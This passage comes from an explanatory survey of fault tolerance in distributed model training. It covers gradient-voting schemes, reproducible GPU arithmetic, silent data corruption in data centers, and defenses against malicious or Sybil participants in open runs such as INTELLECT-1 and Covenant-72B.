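| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% |

With ByzShield, the attacker corrupts 36% fewer gradients on average than with the groups. Against this attacker, groups of three never do better than no repetition, and ByzShield stops doing better once six of the 15 workers are faulty. Repeating work helps only while correct copies outnumber false ones in most of the votes.

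In training tests on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks, ByzShield's accuracy was about 20% higher on average than the other methods'. When nine of 25 workers sent reversed gradients, DETOX's accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, while ByzShield still learned.

### Why honest copies may not match

All these votes depend on honest workers returning exactly the same numbers. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure of this in their experiments. In DETOX, the server replaces a group's result with zero if no value has a majority, so a difference in the last digit between honest workers' results could erase a good gradient.

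Such differences are common because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every operation. In the 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 leaves 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions.

A GPU splits such a sum among many threads that run in parallel. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) write in *Verde* that the order of addition depends on features such as core count and memory size, so two GPU models can give different results for the same program even if both follow the floating-point standard. Even on a single device, rearranging the numbers in memory can change the result.

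A server could accept copies that differ by less than a small tolerance, and Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest grouping similar gradients before the vote. But a faulty worker could then add an error smaller than the tolerance in every round. This would bring back the problem of small errors that go undetected, although with a tolerance meant for rounding errors, they would have to be much smaller than errors hidden among the differences between workers with different data.

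Arun and colleagues, mostly from the distributed training company Gensyn, instead fixed the order of operations. Their library, RepOps, produces the same results, bit for bit, on different GPUs. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute different entries in parallel and in any order. RepOps fixes only the order of additions within each sum.

This is slower because the GPU can do less in parallel. Multiplying large matrices took about 30% to 60% longer than with standard software. Training a Llama language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-center GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. RepOps also handled only 32-bit arithmetic and single-GPU programs, whereas large models train on thousands of GPUs, mostly in 16-bit formats.

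### A referee in place of a vote

With reproducible arithmetic, a client can delegate a whole training run to outside providers and check the result without needing most of them to be honest. Verde does this with refereed delegation, a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs. At least two providers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds where the runs diverged and recomputes only that part. The client can be the referee even without the hardware to train the model.

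Suppose two providers disagree after 8,000 training steps. Each has saved the state of the model 20 times, once every 400 steps, and they settle the dispute as follows:

1. Each provider sends the referee a hash of every saved state. A hash is a short code that, in practice, differs whenever the data differ. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that do not match.
2. The providers rerun those 400 steps and save the state every 20 steps. The referee again finds the first mismatch, and the providers rerun the 20 steps one at a time.
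3. Within the single disputed step, the providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee performs that one operation and rejects the provider whose result is wrong.

The providers rerun 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. The referee uses about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the dispute is about an operation's inputs or the model's structure, the referee can settle it by checking hashes and the client's specification.

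Because the referee can establish who is right, one honest provider is enough. Protecting against f dishonest providers therefore requires f + 1 copies of the work, compared with 2f + 1 for a vote. The scheme applies state machine replication to training. The state consists of the parameters and the optimizer's stored values, and each training step changes it deterministically.

The method fails if all the providers are dishonest, because they can, for example, return the same false result. It also requires extra computation. Running two copies of the Llama job on A100s, each 67% slower than usual, takes about 3.3 times the ordinary amount. But the cryptographic proofs that Boudou and colleagues recommend require far more. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself.

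### Processors that silently give wrong answers

Research on repeated gradients used simulated attackers, but data centers also produce wrong results when there is no attacker. In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju and colleagues (2021) reported that a few processor cores at Google, which they called "mercurial", sometimes computed wrong results after passing the manufacturer's tests. Most software assumes that a broken processor stops, which is roughly Schneider's fail-stop assumption. The researchers called this assumption a "fiction" that had long held up because chips were reliable. Often the only symptom of a mercurial core is a wrong answer, a failure engineers call silent data corruption.

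In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) traced one such fault at Meta. A processor made mistakes when raising certain numbers to a power, and sometimes returned a nonzero result when the answer was zero. The machine's logs showed no problem. The engineers isolated the fault by reducing a 430,000-line program to 60 lines that still triggered it.

Model training is especially exposed to silent hardware errors because it keeps thousands of chips busy for months. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that such heavy use can activate defects that factory tests would miss. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Six of the 419 involved silent data corruption. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it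 trained its Gemini models.

A later report from Meta, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. Both this share and the lower one from the Llama 3 run exclude undetected corruption. The category here is also broader, so the difference does not show that silent corruption has become more common.

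### Training on faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real defects instead of simulated ones. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of operations. Healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

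To measure errors in single parts of the model, the researchers replaced each wrong result with the healthy machine's result before the next part used it. Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values that the attention layers computed while making predictions were wrong, but on most machines fewer than one in 50,000 were. The errors came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100.

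In the next test, Ma and colleagues started every step from the same parameters on all the machines and compared the gradients. The largest error was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, and on most machines the errors stayed below 2%.

As the errors accumulated during pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine stayed almost identical to that on the healthy one, so an operator who watched only the loss would not have noticed a problem. But the parameters drifted apart. One machine computed correctly for 450 steps before its model began to diverge.

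The drift usually did little harm to the finished model. When the machines fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty ones produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The models' answers differed no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. But on one set, the loss jumped on three machines. Two recovered, but on the third the jump came near the end of training, and the model finished with an accuracy of zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine.

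The experiment may overstate the effect of one faulty machine on a large run, because each faulty machine computed its whole model alone. If 1,000 workers send gradients of similar length, a 5.1% error in one of them changes the average by about 0.005%. On the other hand, the comparisons slowed the machines, which reduced the number of errors. One machine that rarely failed under close monitoring produced wrong gradients at every step when Ma and colleagues checked it less often.

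Simulations can cover more cases but may not reproduce the errors accurately. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to model defects in a GPU's circuits. The defects could turn a result into zero, infinity or an invalid value, or flip some of its bits. Most of the bit errors affected more than one bit, so tests that flip one bit at a time miss most of them.

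### Checks and restarts

Ma and colleagues tried to detect the errors with checksums, extra sums that should reveal a mistake in a matrix multiplication, but the checksums were unreliable. They concluded that recomputation may be the best method and suggested adding one spare worker. In each step, the spare repeats the work of one other worker and compares the gradients. With 1,000 workers, this adds 0.1% to the computation and can check each worker once every 1,000 steps. The spare would soon catch a machine that errs in every step, but one that errs rarely might go undetected for a long time.

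Other methods repeat only some of the computation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recompute the latest step when they detect signs of a harmful update. This limited the damage in language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors made during prediction did lasting harm when they affected the part of the attention mechanism that compares words with each other. Their method repeats only that part and monitors the rest, which adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time, compared with at least 100% for repeating the whole computation.

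The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a company that builds models for programming, trained the larger of its two models on 6,144 GPUs. Poolside stress-tests every machine before a run and restarts automatically from the last saved state after a failure. It also compares hashes of the parameters across the run's copies of the model. All the copies apply the same averaged gradient, so their parameters should be identical to the last bit.

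During one run, Poolside found that a single machine was silently making arithmetic errors, which had increased the length of the overall gradient to about a million. The machine had shown only slight symptoms in earlier runs. Poolside removed it, and training recovered after a short period. The engineers had to switch several operations to deterministic versions to compare results exactly. The hashes also exposed software bugs, including one that stored an optimizer setting with more digits in one copy of the model than in the others.

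This comparison applies state machine replication to the one part of training where honest machines should produce the same result. It does not check the gradients. If a machine computes a wrong gradient, the error enters the average, every copy applies the same wrong update, and the hashes still match. But a defective chip will probably also make mistakes in the update eventually, and the comparison detects those.

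### How well the Byzantine model fits

A chip that returns wrong numbers without warning is a Byzantine component by definition. But defective chips fail separately and without a goal, while Krum's proofs assume a coordinated opponent. Defective chips are also rare. If Meta's machines had eight GPUs each, seven faulty ones out of about 4,000 would be less than 0.2%, compared with 45% of workers in one test of Krum.

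Robust aggregation suits these faults poorly. A 5% error in one gradient is usually smaller than the ordinary differences between honest workers, so the median or Krum would not single it out. An overall gradient with a length of a million is obvious without either rule. A robust rule would also discard information from honest workers at every step, even though almost every machine in the run works correctly.

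SIFT's engineers faced similar faults but needed a stronger defense. SIFT had to have the correct answer immediately because an aircraft cannot repeat part of a flight, and this takes three copies of the computation. A training run only has to detect the error, since it can return to a saved state. Two copies are enough for that, and the run can check just a small sample of the work. The main risk is discovering the error late, when the saved states may contain it too.

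Comparison also requires the copies to fail independently, as it did in SIFT. A design flaw in all the chips, or a bug in software that every worker runs, can produce the same wrong gradient everywhere. Using different implementations, as Castro and Liskov recommended, would reduce this risk, but they normally round differently, so their results would not match exactly. RepOps partly resolves this conflict by letting different kinds of GPU produce identical results, although they all still depend on the same library.

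Stress tests also rely on the fact that a defective chip fails at certain temperatures or workloads whether or not anyone is testing it. They can miss a machine under an attacker's control, which can compute correctly during the test and send false gradients once training begins.

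## Model training open to strangers on the internet

A company can stress-test its own machines and remove the bad ones, but the organizers of a training run open to anyone on the internet don't have that control. Participants can join and leave at any time, as in elastic training, and any of them may send false gradients. Methods for handling one of these two problems usually assume that the other is absent.

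### Volunteer training

Scientific projects have long used donated computers. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had over 700,000 volunteers in April 2020. Such projects usually give each computer a separate piece of work, whereas computers that train one model together must combine their results after every step. With the usual averaging methods, one participant that disconnects can stall all the others.

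*Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) reduced this risk by averaging in small groups that change every round. With nine participants, or peers, three groups of three each compute their own average in the first round. In the second, every new group has one peer from each old group, so all nine end up with the overall average. If a peer disconnects, only its current group loses a round. If the groups are chosen at random instead, each round still cuts the average squared distance from the overall average to 26% of its previous value.

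The analysis allows peers to drop out, as long as this does not shift the average too much, but it assumes that every gradient is an unbiased estimate. The mixing that makes the method efficient also spreads false values. If eight peers hold 1 and the ninth sends 50, the ninth peer's group averages 17.3 after the first round, and all nine peers hold 6.4 after the second.

Diskin and colleagues trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model with 17 million parameters, with 40 volunteers who used 91 devices. Between 15 and 35 devices were usually active at once. Each device computed gradients at its own pace, and the group updated the model once it had processed about 4,096 examples in total. When a device left, the next update was delayed but the batch size stayed the same. A device that missed an update downloaded the current model from another peer. Training took eight days, and a comparison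 run on eight data-center GPUs took 1.8 times as long.

The project accepted only volunteers whose usernames were on a list kept by the organizers. A central server checked each volunteer's login before issuing a temporary pass, and peers rejected messages that lacked a valid pass and signature. This kept out bots and uninvited attackers, but an approved volunteer with a defective GPU could still send wrong gradients.

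### Checking gradients without a trusted server

Four researchers who had worked on these systems then designed a protocol for peers that do not trust each other. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, assume that the training data are public, so any peer can recompute any other peer's gradient. This excludes federated learning. In each step, the peers do the following:

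1. Each peer selects its batch of data with a publicly known random seed and computes a gradient.
2. It cuts the gradient into n parts, broadcasts a hash of each part, and sends part j to peer j.
3. Peer j combines the n versions of part j by centered clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
4. The peers jointly generate a random number that no peer can predict or control. It determines who checks whom.
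5. Each chosen validator recomputes one other peer's gradient and compares the hashes. It does this instead of computing its own gradient for the next step.
6. If a validator reports a mismatch, all peers recompute the disputed gradient. They ban the accused if the gradient was wrong, and the accuser if it was right.

Splitting the gradient spreads the server's work over all the peers. Each peer sends and receives roughly as much data as in ordinary averaging, plus a number of short messages that grows with the square of the number of peers. With 64 peers, that square is about 4,000, which is small compared with the millions of entries in a gradient.

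The hashes prevent a peer from changing its gradient after it learns who will be checked. They also expose equivocation, because peers sign their broadcasts and two different signed hashes for the same gradient prove that the sender cheated, much as two conflicting signed orders exposed the treacherous commander. Comparing hashes requires honest peers to compute bit-for-bit identical gradients, which takes the reproducible arithmetic described earlier.

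A peer could also compute its own gradient correctly but return a false result in step 3. The protocol tests for this by checking that the clipped differences from the result add up to zero, as they do when a peer repeats centered clipping until the result stops changing. For the seven reports with two 50s and a clipping limit of 0.5, the correct result is 1.25. The clipped differences add up to −1 for the honest reports and +1 for the two false ones. If the peer returned 1.35 instead, all the clipped differences would add up to −0.4, and the other peers would notice.

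Broadcasting every difference would require too much communication for long vectors, so each peer multiplies its difference by the same random vector, entry by entry, and broadcasts only the sum of the products. These sums must also add up to zero. The peers choose the random vector only after the aggregating peer has committed to its result, so that peer cannot design an error that the test will miss. An accomplice could still misreport its own number to hide the error, but it risks a ban if a validator checks its work.

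Some offenses leave no proof. For example, if peer A complains that peer B never sent its data, the others cannot tell who is lying. The protocol lets A remove B, but A must leave too. Honest peers never use this rule against each other, so each use removes at least one malicious peer. If seven of 16 peers are malicious, removing one of them along with an honest peer lowers the malicious share from 43.8% to 42.9%, regardless of which peer started the removal.

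### Why bans change the guarantee

Centered clipping limits the harm an attacker can do in one step, and the random checks limit how many times it can do so. With n peers, f of them malicious, and v validators per step, the chance that an honest validator checks a particular attacker in a given step is about v(n − f)/n². For 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and one validator, this is 3.5%. An attacker that cheats in every step would therefore be caught after about 28 steps on average, or sooner once the peers have banned some of the other attackers.

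Worker momentum, by contrast, leaves attackers in the run, so they can slow training until the end. Suppose the goal is a gradient of length ε, and σ² is the variance of an honest gradient. Leaving out constants, the terms that attackers add to the number of steps are:

- (f/n)·σ²/ε⁴ with centered clipping and momentum
- n·f·σ²/(v·ε²) with random checks and bans

Halving ε multiplies the first term by 16 and the second by only 4. The number of steps added by ordinary sampling noise also rises by a factor of 16, so at high enough accuracy, a run with bans takes about as many steps as one without attackers.

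Banning works only if banned peers stay out, and the proofs assume that the set of malicious peers doesn't change during training. For a version that also clips gradients to handle rare, very large errors, the convergence theorems for convex losses hold only if at most about 15% of peers are malicious. With 16 peers and one validator, the limit is two malicious peers. The experiments used a much larger share of malicious peers.

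### Tests with almost half the peers malicious

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, seven of them malicious. The malicious peers behaved correctly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. The attacks included enormous reversed gradients, false labels, gradients 1,000 steps out of date, and the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues.

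With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough to recover from every attack except the small shifts, which took two validators, or an eighth of the run's computing power. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. The entry-by-entry median, the geometric median and ordinary centered clipping failed against most of the attacks, even with a trusted server. When nobody attacked, the protocol's final accuracy was 0.6% lower than plain averaging's under strong clipping and 0.1% higher under weak clipping.

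Attackers that cheated only in every tenth step stayed in the run longer but did less harm at any one time, and one validator was enough to stop them.

The larger tests used ALBERT-large, the type of language model that the Bengali volunteers had trained. With 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators, the peers banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps. The loss returned to normal after about 150 steps. Even during an attack, robust aggregation took less than 4% of the time per step, not counting the validators' work.

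These language-model tests did not include the small shifts or the short reversed gradients of Xie and colleagues. Both require the attackers to compute the honest average first, which was hard to do efficiently across separate machines. The 64-machine result also comes from only two attacks, each run once. The evidence is therefore strongest for obvious attacks by a fixed group of peers.

### Fake identities

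All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of malicious participants, but one person can exceed that limit by registering under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose 100 honest workers use a rule that tolerates any f below n/2. If an attacker with one laptop registers 101 names, n becomes 201 and f becomes 101, so the guarantee no longer applies. SIFT's fixed wiring prevented this, but on the internet creating a new name takes almost no effort, and a banned attacker can return under another one.

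Signatures do not help, because they prove only that two messages came from the same key. An open run must instead make identities scarce. It can admit participants by invitation, as the Bengali project did, and rely on the organizers' judgment. It can also require a stake, a deposit that participants lose if caught cheating. At $1,000 per identity, the attacker above would need $101,000. But confiscating a deposit is fair only with proof of the offense, which is easier to obtain for a wrong calculation on public data than for an unusual gradient from private data. With proof of work, participants must use computing power, so f becomes a limit on the attacker's share of the hardware.

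Gorbunov and colleagues combine proof of work with reputation, using the training itself as the work. A newcomer computes gradients that other peers check but leave out of the update. The newcomer becomes trusted after T approvals from randomly chosen validators, but one missing or false gradient gets it banned. At any time, there can be at most half as many newcomers on trial as trusted peers.

As a result, an attacker gains nothing by splitting one computer between several identities. Suppose T is 10 and an attacker has one GPU. If the GPU does all the work for a single identity, that identity becomes trusted. If it divides the work evenly between two, each passes all ten checks with probability 1/2<sup>10</sup>, so the expected number of trusted identities is only about 0.002. The argument assumes that nobody can copy a gradient or compute it by a shortcut.

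Gorbunov and colleagues call this method a heuristic. Their convergence proofs do not cover it, and their attack tests used a fixed set of peers. They also acknowledge two weaknesses. Malicious validators can approve each other without doing the calculations and use the time saved to support more identities, so the method works only if attackers have somewhat less than half of the total computing power. Banned attackers can also return after enough honest work, which would take about 1,250 steps with 100 peers, 20 of them malicious, ten validators per step and T = 100. T must be large enough for the model to recover between attacks.

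### INTELLECT-1: many providers, no strangers

In October and November 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with ten billion parameters, on machines in North America, Europe and Asia. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that 30 providers supplied the computing power and that up to 14 machines, each with eight H100 GPUs, trained the model at a time. To reduce communication, each machine trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before the machines averaged their changes.

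Each machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any machine that sent none for six seconds. If a machine failed while the others were averaging, they tried again without it. When a new machine joined, training paused while it downloaded the model from one of the others, which took up to an hour. In practice, training continued through gradual changes in the number of machines, but when four of 12 machines disappeared at once, the team returned to a saved state.

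These measures handle crash faults. The machines computed a plain average in a ring, as EDL does, so one false contribution could have changed the model by any amount. Before sending its numbers, each machine clipped values more than six standard deviations from the mean. But it calculated the mean and standard deviation from its own numbers, so a vector 1,000 times too long would have passed unchanged. The run depended on its participants being known, and a later report classifies it as open only to approved participants. The report gives Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's Psyche network, the same classification.

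Prime Intellect's next run used untrusted machines for a task that is easier to check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. Outside machines generate the answers, validators check that these came from the correct model without tampering, and separate training machines compute the updates. The check, called TOPLOC, works even when different GPUs round differently. Because the outside machines never send gradients, a false gradient can come only from the training machines. Losing an outside machine also matters less in this design. For example, *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a time limit and reassigns it if the worker does not return it in time.

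### Covenant-72B: open participation with a validator

A larger run let anyone with suitable hardware contribute updates to the model itself. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that the company Covenant AI trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Participants registered on the Bittensor blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs, so running a second working identity was expensive.

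Each participant trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and uploaded a compressed summary of the changes to its copy of the model. A system called Gauntlet then decided which contributions to use:

- A validator tested some of the contributions on small batches of text, comparing the model's loss with and without each one. It kept a long-term ranking because a single test is noisy.
- It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. For example, a contribution that lowered the loss by 0.02 on assigned text and 0.03 on other text would get a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work.
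- It checked that every participant was active and had the current model.
- The system scaled the selected contributions relative to their median length before averaging them, so that nobody could dominate with an enormous vector.

The run used at most 20 contributions per round. On average, 24.4 participants were active and 16.9 contributed, so others could quickly replace those who left. When participation fell below expectations, the team extended the training schedule.

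At least 70 identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as the minimum number of participants, since an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer independent participants.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than Llama 2 on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that open training can produce a competent model, but not one close to the best of 2026.

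Gauntlet's loss test takes much less GPU time than the recomputation that Gorbunov and colleagues use. Recomputing one contribution would occupy eight B200 GPUs for about 20 minutes, whereas the loss test only runs the model on a few batches. But it is a weaker check, because a contribution could pass it and still plant a backdoor. Scaling by length does not prevent this either.

The participants also had to trust the validator, which chose the contributions that entered the model. A dishonest or compromised validator could have admitted false updates or excluded honest participants. The run depended on the blockchain and on Cloudflare R2, a commercial storage service through which participants exchanged their updates. The run did not require trust in each participant, but it kept a central point of trust, much like the reliable server in Krum's proofs.

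| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Participants | 30 providers, up to 14 machines at once | at least 70 identities, 16.9 per round on average |
| Admission | approved participants | open registration |
| Response to departures | removal after six seconds of silence | replacement by other active participants |
| Checks on updates | plain average of all updates | loss tests, copying test, scaling by length |
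| Main object of trust | every participant | the validator |

Both runs were a real test of how their systems handle participants leaving, but there is much less evidence that their defenses against false updates work. INTELLECT-1 relied on controlling who could join. The Covenant-72B results cover benchmarks, communication and participation, but include no tests with planted attackers. Some of its participants may have cheated, but nobody knows which ones, so nobody can calculate how many false updates Gauntlet missed. Gorbunov and colleagues did plant attackers, but they used a fixed list of peers and a model about 4,000 times smaller than Covenant-72B.

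### Problems that remain in late 2026

*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, an October 2026 review by Luo, Cai and colleagues, considers whether universities and smaller organizations could train language models together on scattered, unequal hardware. The team also built such a system, which has a central server in the cloud and averages updates without a robust aggregation rule. A crashed client can identify itself with a one-time token and resume within about ten seconds. The team used the system to train models with up to one billion parameters at a few university sites.

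Luo and colleagues write that models of around 70 billion parameters will require new strategies. Covenant-72B had already reached that size, but each of its participants had at least eight of the fastest GPUs, while the review is about much weaker and more varied machines. Methods that work on uniform hardware may fail on such machines. For example, the averaging method behind INTELLECT-1 quickly diverged in the team's own test with its recommended settings.

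They find that existing systems for tolerating faults such as departures assume managed clusters with fast connections and similar machines. Open training still needs a simple way to detect failures over unreliable links and a way to bring newcomers up to date without stopping everyone else, as INTELLECT-1 had to do.

Luo and colleagues consider it an open question whether the median and the trimmed mean keep their guarantees against false updates for large language models. Theory gives reason to doubt it, because the worst-case error of both methods includes a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that factor is about 270,000. The error in an actual run might be far smaller, but the teams behind the public runs have not measured it.

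Paying participants creates another problem, because a participant may cheat to earn more without wanting to harm the model. Luo and colleagues note that rewards based on computing time do not depend on whether the work was useful. Another method estimates how much each participant improved the model, but its scores change with the aggregation rule. Neither method accounts for timing, although the same work may help much more early in training than after progress has slowed. Luo and colleagues conclude that open training needs payment rules that are hard to exploit and require little enough computation to apply during the run.
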